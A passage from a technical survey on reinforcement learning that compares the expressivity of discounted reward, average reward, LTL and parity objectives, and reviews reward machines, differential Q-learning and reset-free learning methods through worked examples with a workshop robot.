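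This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only finite histories. Removing the steps of a finite history one by one eventually leaves the empty history, which has utility 0, so the rewards account for all of the original history's utility. A finite history neither satisfies nor violates a parity objective. To compare policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues also assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, for every n from some point on, its distribution over n-step histories is at least as good. They present this as one simple way among others to handle infinite sequences.

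Under this assumption, no preference over finite histories reproduces the robot's Büchi objective for all strategies. The benchmark is a run that alternates between A and B forever. Another run is *behind* at step n if its first n steps are not at least as good as the benchmark's. A run that stops visiting B should rank below the benchmark, so it must be behind at infinitely many steps. Now suppose the robot waits in A until it is behind, visits B once, and repeats this forever. Each wait ends, because a run that stayed in A from then on would be behind at some later step. The robot therefore visits B infinitely often and should tie with the benchmark, but it ranks below the benchmark because it is behind infinitely often. The argument does not use the fifth axiom, so rewards that depend on the whole history do not help either.

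Mean payoff fares better. Bowling and colleagues proved that if two policies have well-defined averages and one average is higher, the policy with the higher average also has the higher total reward from some point on. Comparing totals also breaks ties between policies with equal averages. In the earlier example it favours Wait over Waste, as bias optimality does. If an average never settles, though, comparing totals may give no preference. The total reward of the robot whose average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 repeatedly rises above and falls below that of a robot that averages 1/2, whereas the liminf of the averages favours the steady robot.

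### Comparing temporal logic, average reward and discounted reward

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms for specifying an objective and determined, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express the second. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies are positional but may be randomised, and the discount factor is constant.

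LTL, average reward and discounted reward are incomparable, meaning that for any two of them, each can express rankings that the other cannot. Three small environments are enough to show this.

- **Staying put.** The agent can stay in its starting state or move to another state and remain there forever. The policy that never leaves should rank first and all others should tie. Discounted reward cannot express this, because a very small chance of leaving barely changes the discounted value, as in the earlier example of the robot that may break down. Average reward and the LTL formula "never leave" both give 1 to the policy that never leaves and 0 to the rest.
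- **Two routes.** An upper and a lower route lead to the same final state, and the agent should take the upper one. LTL and discounted reward can express this easily, but average reward ignores the route.
- **Three actions.** There is one state with three actions, and always taking the first should rank above always taking the second, which should rank above always taking the third. Either kind of reward can do this. An LTL formula is simply true or false on each of the three runs, so it cannot put them in three different places, and neither can a parity objective.

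The table adds the two-state task and the robot's Büchi objective. It also includes discounted reward machines, where a finite automaton reads the run and issues the rewards.

| Ranking | Discounted reward | Average reward | LTL | Discounted reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | no | yes | yes | no |
| Two routes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Three actions | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A different action in each of two states | no | no | yes | yes |
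| The robot keeps returning to B | no | no | yes | no |

Some of these failures depend on the discount factor being constant. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching B, with a discount factor of 1 until then and 0 afterwards. Its expected total is the probability that it ever reaches B, which is 1 for every p above 0 and 0 for p = 0, as the Büchi objective requires. This works only because the policies are positional, since a robot with memory could visit B once, collect the reward and never go back. Subramani and colleagues leave transition-dependent discounts to future work.

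### Risk and several objectives

Designers often want several things at once. Skalse and Abate studied rules for combining several discounted rewards, such as ranking policies lexicographically, maximising the smallest reward, or maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold. They proved that if a single Markov reward ranks policies as the rule does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Except in degenerate cases, these rules are not equivalent to weighted sums, so no Markov reward can express them.

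Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. An owner may prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a concave utility function, under which each extra unit is worth less than the last. Skalse and Abate showed that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards can rank all infinite trajectories in the same order only if one total is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A Markov reward therefore cannot express such a concave utility of another reward's total. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which the state may not record.

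Bowling and colleagues reply that such goals violate one of their axioms, and that expanding the state can sometimes fix this. In their example, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two random outcomes are equally likely and the designer subtracts c times the variance from the expected total. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − c/4, and choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1. If c is above 2, choosing the opposite scores higher, but the agent can do this only if its state includes the first reward.

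Mean-payoff parity objectives violate the axioms even with a larger state, at least if one applies the axioms to infinite runs. Suppose runs A and B satisfy the parity objective with average payoffs of 0.9 and 0.5, and run C violates it and so has a payoff of −∞. Any mixture that includes C also has an expected payoff of −∞. No mixture of A and C is therefore as good as B, which violates continuity. A is better than B, but mixing each of them with C makes the two equally good, which violates independence.

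Subramani and colleagues ask whether an objective that violates the axioms can be reasonable. For mean-payoff parity, the answer seems mixed. Refusing to trade correctness for output is a sensible policy for a power controller. But an owner who takes the −∞ assigned to failure literally must be indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance of failure and certain failure, which few owners would be.

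### Parity as a limit of discounted rewards

Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, credit an older connection between parity and discounting to Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Rupak Majumdar, who in 2003 related parity games to discounted games in which different states have different discount factors.

Gimbert and Zielonka give each state s a priority π(s), a positive weight w(s) and a reward r(s). For a small number δ, the discount factor of s is

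λ(s) = 1 − w(s) δ^π(s).

One can read this as a game that stops with probability 1 − λ(s) at each visit to s, at which point the controller receives r(s) as its only reward. With δ = 0.01 and weights of 1, the probability of stopping is 1% at a state of priority 1, 0.01% at priority 2 and 0.0001% at priority 3. Low priorities therefore dominate, and more so as δ shrinks.

In the limit this gives the *priority mean payoff*, which is the weighted average of the rewards at states with the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often. If every state has the same priority and weight, this is the ordinary mean payoff. If the reward is 1 at states with even priority and 0 at states with odd priority, it is a parity objective under the lowest-priority convention.

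Suppose the robot stays in A for 98 steps before each trip, so that it spends 99 steps in A for each step in B. Give A priority 3 and reward 0, and B priority 2 and reward 1. The expected payment is roughly the chance that the game stops in B, which is 0.50 for δ = 0.01, 0.91 for δ = 0.001 and 0.99 for δ = 0.0001. A robot that never visits B gets 0 for every δ. The two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues follow the same pattern, because their choice γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ) corresponds to priority 1 for accepting states and priority 2 for the rest, with a reward of 1 at accepting states only.

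In 2007 Gimbert and Zielonka proved for MDPs that the discounted values converge to the priority mean payoff. The 2010 paper extended this to games with chance and an opponent. It also showed that the best discounted strategies, which by Blackwell's argument stop changing once δ is small enough, are then optimal for the priority mean payoff. Letting the discount factors approach 1 one after another is easier, but optimal discounted strategies are then no longer guaranteed to be optimal for the priority mean payoff.

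For any parity objective on the states of a finite MDP, some Markov reward with state-dependent discounts therefore leads to an optimal policy, and the designer does not have to know that policy in advance. This is a better result for the reward hypothesis than the trivial construction above. The reward still does not rank all policies correctly, because for a fixed δ the robot's value remains continuous in p. The designer also has to choose δ, and Gimbert and Zielonka left open how small it must be. The bounds by Gaubert and colleagues described earlier are for a single discount factor.

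### Enlarging the state

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that many of these failures arise because the state leaves out something the goal depends on. If the state in the two-state task includes the last action, a reward of 1 for each change of action is enough. David Abel and several co-authors described a general construction of this kind in 2022. Bowling and colleagues let the designer observe more than the agent does, and suggest that the designer's state could include a finite-state machine, so that the fifth axiom has to hold only for the enlarged state. For omega-regular objectives, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that a plain reward function with average reward cannot always preserve optimal policies, even if the transition probabilities are known, but that a reward machine can.

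The opposing view is that this moves the specification out of the reward. In the request-and-grant example, the automaton contains the whole goal and the rewards only indicate its state, so someone must first specify the goal in another language. And if the state may grow without limit, any utility function over finite histories can be written as a reward, so the hypothesis rules out little for such histories.

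Skalse and Abate raise a related objection with the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Each environment has a reward that expresses it, but no single reward does so in all of them. The designer must therefore work out which states allow a return, and people use reinforcement learning precisely when they lack that knowledge. Abel and colleagues likewise proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but none that suits them all.

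The 2026 thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* ranks reward machines below LTL and omega-automata, on the grounds that they are equivalent to regular expressions and cannot specify infinite sequences. This is a fair description of what a machine can detect in finitely many steps. But the long-run average of its rewards depends on the whole infinite run, which is why the 2024 translation can work. The limitation does apply with discounting, as the robot's row in the table shows, so an assessment of reward machines has to specify how the rewards are added up.

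Another option is to keep the small state and use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the two-state task, if one reward gives 1 for action 1, the other gives 1 for action 2, and each must average at least 1/2, only the two acceptable policies qualify.

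The two sides accept the same theorems but disagree about whether an automaton or an extra reward still counts as "reward". The answer makes little difference to an engineer who already has a parity automaton. It matters more when a program has to infer the reward from human judgements because, as Subramani and colleagues note, many such methods assume that the reward depends only on the latest transition. If people approve of an agent because it varies its actions, and the state does not record the last action, such a method cannot find a reward that fits their judgements, however much feedback it receives.

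## Learning with average reward instead of discounting, 2021 to 2026

Reward machines with average reward are useful only to an agent that can learn to maximise average reward. Most learning algorithms instead maximise discounted reward and rely on regular resets to a starting state, which are rarely possible outside simulation. An agent that is regularly reset also has less need to learn how to recover from bad states.

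Discounting may require a γ very close to 1, and Kazemi and colleagues add that a neural network may not be precise enough for such a γ. For the machine with cheap and thorough repairs, a γ of 0.9999 gives every state a value of about 78,000, but choosing the thorough repair over the cheap one adds only 6.6, so an error of one part in 10,000 is enough to reverse the choice.

Abhishek Naik and colleagues argued in 2019 that discounting may not identify a best policy when an agent uses a limited network. If the agent stores its policy in a table, some policy is best from every state. A limited network may be able to represent one policy that is better from state 1 and another that is better from state 2, but none that is best from both. Choosing between them requires weighting the starting states, and a run that never restarts provides no weights. A policy's average reward is a single number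 that does not depend on the starting state, unless the policy splits the states into separate regions.

### Differential Q-learning

Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, introduced differential Q-learning. It drops the discount factor from Q-learning and subtracts r̄, a running estimate of the best possible gain. When the agent takes a in s, receives r and arrives in s′, it computes an error δ and uses it twice:

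δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ

r̄ ← r̄ + η α δ

Here α is the step size and η is a positive constant. If δ is zero on average for every state and action, the estimates satisfy Howard's equation for the best gain, with r̄ as the gain and the largest Q in each state as the bias.

While the workshop robot stays in A and staying has the highest estimated value, the two Q terms cancel and δ is 1 − r̄, so r̄ climbs towards 1. Leaving A ends up worth 2 less than staying, because a trip to B takes two steps that earn no reward. If η is 0.1 and every estimate starts at 0, the values settle at about 4.33 for staying, 3.33 for returning from B and 2.33 for leaving A. These values sum to 10 because each update changes r̄ by η times the change in the sum of the Q values, so r̄ is always a tenth of that sum, and r̄ settles at 1. The policy depends only on the differences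 between the values.

Averaging the rewards the agent receives would be a simpler way to estimate the gain, but exploration distorts the average. A robot that leaves A one time in twenty just to explore averages about 0.905, whereas r̄ in differential Q-learning still converges to 1. Once the table reflects that a trip lowers total reward by 2, an exploratory trip produces an error of zero and does not change r̄.

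Earlier algorithms dealt with this differently. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) describes Anton Schwartz's R-learning of 1993, in which the agent skips the update of r̄ after exploratory actions. The paper also describes a variant for actions of different lengths, which subtracts r̄ times the action's duration. Jinane Abounadi, Dimitri Bertsekas and Vivek Borkar developed RVI Q-learning around 2000. In place of a separate r̄, it subtracts a reference value, such as the current estimate for one chosen state and action.

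Wan and colleagues compared RVI Q-learning with their own algorithm, Differential Q-learning, on a queueing task. Customers with priorities 1, 2, 4 or 8 wait for one of ten servers. The agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front of the queue, and the reward for serving a customer equals that customer's priority. Differential Q-learning typically rose from about 2.2 per step, the result of accepting everyone, to about 2.6 within 80,000 steps, close to the best possible reward of about 2.7. Its learning speed varied little with the settings. RVI Q-learning did equally well with a good reference state-action pair, but poorly when the reference was a state with all ten servers free, which rarely occurs. Choosing a good reference therefore requires some idea of which states a good policy visits often.

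The convergence proof for differential Q-learning covers communicating MDPs. It requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state, that no state-action pair become vanishingly rare relative to the others, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The biases that solve the average-reward optimality equation must also be unique up to a constant. An MDP with two equally profitable workshops joined by a costly road violates the uniqueness condition, because the workshops' biases can differ by any amount up to the cost of the trip.

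### Translating any omega-regular objective

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that reward functions without memory are not enough, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The workshop robot has the same graph as the car, so suppose it must visit B exactly once. A robot that visits B once and then stays in A forever has the same average reward as one that never leaves A, because both averages equal the reward for staying in A. Any such reward function that makes the correct policy optimal therefore makes the other one optimal too.

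In a second example, Le and colleagues showed that the problem also arises with a prefix-independent objective, which requires the agent to keep visiting goal states. Action a takes the agent to a goal state permanently with probability p, and otherwise to a dead end. Action b keeps it at the start, but with probability q per step it briefly visits another goal state. If p is 1 and q is 0, only a satisfies the objective, so staying in the goal state must have a higher average reward than waiting at the start. If p is slightly lower and q slightly higher, b satisfies the objective with probability 1 and a does not, but the average rewards barely change, so a still has the higher one. No single reward function is therefore right for all values of p and q, which the designer does not know.

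A reward machine can use its memory to avoid both problems. Le and colleagues pick an end component that allows only one action in each state and still visits an accepting state again and again. For the robot, the permitted actions are to leave A and to return from B. The machine runs the specification automaton and gives a reward of 1 per step inside the component, but stops giving rewards permanently if the agent does anything else there. Rewarding every step in any end component that contains an accepting state would fail for the robot's Büchi objective, because A and B together form such a component and the robot would earn full reward by staying in A forever.

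The average reward is then 1 for a robot that alternates and 0 for one that stays in A for 98 steps before each trip, although both satisfy the Büchi objective. Some policies that are optimal for the specification thus score badly, so average reward does not rank all policies correctly. But a policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the specification, and the best values of the two are equal. Every policy with the best average reward is therefore optimal for the specification, and an agent that comes close to the best average reward also comes close to the best probability of satisfying it.

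For "visit B exactly once", the automaton counts visits to B up to two. The only suitable component is the one in which the agent stays in A after exactly one visit to B.

| What the robot does | Satisfies the specification? | Rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never visits B | no | always 0 | 0 |
| Visits B once, then stays in A forever | yes | 0 at first, then always 1 | 1 |
| Visits B once, stays in A for 1,000 steps, visits B again | no | 1 for about 1,000 steps, then always 0 | 0 |

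To build this machine, the designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records the ones it has observed and looks for suitable components among them. In the example, it gives no reward until the robot has visited B, returned to A, and stayed there for one step. The machine has then observed the loop, and it gives a reward of 1 for each further step in A. In an environment with chance, a component found this way may be false because one of its actions has a rare outcome that has not yet occurred. An agent that keeps using the action will eventually see that outcome with probability 1, and the machine then revises its list of components.

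The record makes the machine much larger. The product in this example has eight possible transitions, so there are up to 256 records and 1,536 machine states, compared with four states if the designer knows the transitions in advance. The machine also has to read the environment's states and the agent's actions. Alur and colleagues had shown that a machine that reads only the labels cannot preserve optimal policies in general.

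Le and colleagues went back to discounting to learn the best average reward, but with a γ that rises with each stage. In stage k, they run a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with γ = 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². With probability 1, only finitely many stages fail, as in the staged algorithm for reachability described earlier. Since a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best average reward, so does every policy from some stage on. In the earlier choice between Take and Wait, Wait is worth k − 11 more than Take in stage k, so every successful stage from the twelfth on returns Wait. In the eleven-state climb, γ is not high enough until about the ten-billionth stage.

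This result settled two questions that Alur and colleagues had left open: whether such a translation to average reward exists, and whether an agent can learn LTL objectives in the limit. It gives no bound on the number of samples needed, and no such bound is possible here without further assumptions. The algorithm needs a simulator, so it does not help an agent that has only one run.

### Learning in one unbroken run

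In 2022, Kazemi and colleagues published a method for learning without resets, which they extended in 2026. Avoiding resets limits the method to a narrower range of problems. The environment must be communicating, so that the agent can recover from any mistake, and the specification must be an absolute liveness property. At least one run must satisfy such a property, and adding any finite beginning to a satisfying run must give another satisfying run. "Visit B at least once" and "visit B infinitely often" qualify. "Never enter B" and "visit B exactly once" do not, because the added beginning might include a visit to B.

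Absolute liveness properties include every prefix-independent property that some run satisfies, and no fixed number of priorities is enough for all of them. A designer can also turn any satisfiable LTL formula φ into an absolute liveness property by writing F φ, which requires only that φ hold from some step on. But this changes the requirement, for example from "never fall off the ledge" to "eventually stop falling off the ledge".

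In a communicating MDP, the highest probability of satisfying such a property is either 0 or 1, because an agent that can reach an accepting end component can keep trying until it does. This removes the problem with the early reward schemes, in which frequent rewards could outweigh a risk of permanent failure. Kazemi and colleagues can therefore use a simple reward of 1 for each accepting transition.

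The automaton can still get stuck. Suppose the specification is "eventually stay in A forever", and the automaton guesses too early that the final stay has begun. If the robot then visits B, the automaton reaches a dead end. The robot can go back to A, but nothing it does there earns a reward, so without episode resets it stops learning. The method gives the agent an extra action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment unchanged, for a penalty c. If the agent uses this action only finitely often, acceptance depends only on the part of the run after the last use. By absolute liveness, if that part satisfies the specification, so does the whole run.

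An agent that resets the automaton forever may violate the specification, so the penalty c has to outweigh any reward the agent gains by doing so. If every positional policy that keeps resetting does so at least once every 200 steps on average, any c below −200 is enough. This frequency depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer does not know, so c has to be tuned, like ζ and γ. For a suitable c, and under the conditions of Wan and colleagues, differential Q-learning converges to a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the specification.

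The algorithm learns only positional policies in the product, which helps because a robot with infinite memory could make its average reward tend to 1, whatever the penalty, without ever settling in A. It could stay in A for 1 step, visit B and reset the automaton, stay in A for 2 steps, visit B and reset again, and so on.

The 2026 version also covers weakly communicating MDPs, which may have additional states that every policy eventually leaves for good. For these MDPs, a run that satisfies the specification must also still satisfy it after any finite beginning is removed.

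### Benchmarks with and without resets

In their first experiment, Kazemi and colleagues compared their method, without resets, to the goal-reaching scheme of 2018 and the two-discount scheme of 2019. They drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and task, and trained each for 10 million steps. On many tasks, no combination worked for the older schemes. On every task, at least one combination for the average-reward method satisfied the specification with probability 1, though many did not. Neither older scheme had the action that resets the automaton, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage comes from average reward itself.

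In a second experiment, they allowed the older schemes to use episode resets and tuned all three methods by hand. The table gives the learning times in seconds for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Product states | Average reward, no resets | Goal-reaching scheme, with resets | Two discount factors, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
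| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Average reward was fastest on three of the ten tasks and tied on one. A discounted scheme was faster on the other six, including the two largest. If resets are easy, these results give little reason to abandon discounting. The tuned penalties ranged from −1 on most tasks to −150 on *adverse*.

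### Earning reward while satisfying the specification

Kazemi and colleagues also maximise mean payoff among the policies that satisfy the specification with the highest probability. As with mean-payoff parity games, the optimal policy may need infinite memory, so the agent learns a near-optimal finite-memory policy. Its state includes an extra bit, which flips from 0 to 1 with probability β at each step. While the bit is 0, the agent receives its ordinary rewards. While it is 1, the agent receives those rewards minus a penalty large enough to make every step worse than any step with the bit at 0. An accepting transition resets the bit to 0.

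With β = 0.01, the workshop robot stays in A for 100 steps on average, until the bit flips, and then makes a trip to B. Its average reward is 100/102, or about 0.98, and smaller values of β bring this closer to 1. In seven tests, with products of up to 896 states, the learned policies satisfied the specification with probability 1 and came within about 0.1 of the best average reward.

Lowering β towards 0 during the run turns the learned policy into an optimal one with infinite memory. The theorem requires only that β tend to 0, but β must also fall slowly enough for the bit to keep flipping. If β is 1/i² at step i, the bit flips only finitely often with probability 1, and the robot eventually stays in A forever.

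*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) had already combined a Büchi objective with discounted reward. In the main example, a robot patrols four corner rooms of an office, and a dangling electrical wire blocks the direct way between two of them. The robot can take the long way round or try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5. If an ordinary reward machine gives reward for each completed round, the benefit of the shorter route outweighs the risk. An omega-regular reward machine also marks completed rounds as accepting, and uses reward only to choose between policies that are equally likely to complete rounds forever.

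The agent learns such a policy in two phases. In the first, it collects undiscounted rewards and moves to the second with probability 0.01 per step, which gives the same expected total as discounting with a factor of 0.99. In the second, it pursues the Büchi objective through the goal-reaching scheme, with a large bonus at the goal. Q-learning handled nine test problems with up to 1,254 product states, in under three minutes each.

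For the workshop robot, combining the Büchi objective with discounted reward gives very different results from using mean payoff. Staying in A forever is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, but it violates the Büchi objective. If the robot stays in A for 1,000 steps and then alternates between A and B forever, it satisfies the objective and loses less than 0.005. Longer stays lose even less, so no policy is optimal. More importantly for the owner, the robot earns nothing after those 1,000 steps, yet this hardly changes the discounted total. Discounted reward therefore suits costs and preferences near the start of a run, while an owner who wants steady output needs mean payoff.

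### Irreversible decisions and slow environments

Many environments are not communicating. A robot that goes down a steep slope may be unable to climb back, to use an example from Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*. Their algorithm allows for such decisions without using discounting to approximate average reward, but it needs to know which transitions are possible. It works as follows:

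1. Divide the states into regions where the agent can move around freely and remain, and states that it only passes through.
2. Use RVI Q-learning to estimate the best average reward within each region.
3. At the same time, use ordinary Q-learning to decide whether to stay in each region or leave it, and by which exit.

Suppose an agent can earn an average reward of 0.5 by staying in its current region, or leave through a one-way door that leads with equal probability to a region where it can average 0.8 or one where it can average 0.1. Leaving yields 0.45 on average, so the agent should stay. Yu and Heidt proved that the algorithm's estimates converge to the highest achievable average reward from every state and that, after some finite time, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. The agent may need several runs, because within a single run it cannot return to some regions after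 leaving them.

This algorithm suits the reward machines of Le and colleagues, which usually produce products that are not communicating. A designer who knows the possible transitions can use their small machine, which is about the size of the automaton, and then run the algorithm on the product. In principle, this covers every omega-regular objective without requiring a discount factor close to 1.

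Environments that change slowly are difficult for all of these methods. Suppose a factory earns 1 per step when demand is high and 0 when it is low, and demand switches about once in a million steps. The long-run average is 0.5, but a period of 100,000 steps will usually show an average of 0 or 1. Le and colleagues note that an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz has a PAC guarantee if the designer knows how long the averages take to settle, but this is rarely known in a new environment.

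### Neural networks

All the convergence theorems above assume that the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action. Differential Q-learning has an additional problem with a neural network, because the network adjusts weights that many estimates share. An update to a table changes Q(s, a) by exactly αδ, but an update to a network can change it by a different amount. Rojas and Lee (2026) show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* that when the estimates are linear in a list of features, the change is αδ times the squared length of the feature vector. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and a squared length of 4, the estimate moves by 0.2 instead of 0.05.

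Differential Q-learning uses the temporal-difference error δ to update both its table of action values and its estimate r̄ of the average reward. Its convergence proof relies on the two changing in a fixed proportion, so a discrepancy between δ and the actual change in the value estimates matters. Rojas and Lee measured this discrepancy on a pendulum task and on the Atari game Breakout. It was greater with more complex networks, such as one with 6.7 million parameters instead of 0.4 million, and it shrank as learning settled down. They found that updating r̄ with the actual change instead of δ can affect how well deep average-reward algorithms perform.

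Reward centering is a compromise that keeps the discount factor but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. In the repair example with γ = 0.9999, centering removes the 78,000 that all the values share and leaves the gap of 6.6 between the two repairs, which a network can represent much more easily. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) applied centering to soft actor-critic, a widely used deep learning algorithm for continuous control, but performance still fell on some tasks when γ was large. In 2024, Hisaki and Ono built a version of soft actor-critic for average reward, using RVI Q-learning. These algorithms maximise ordinary rewards, and Kazemi and colleagues left extending their own method to neural networks for future work.
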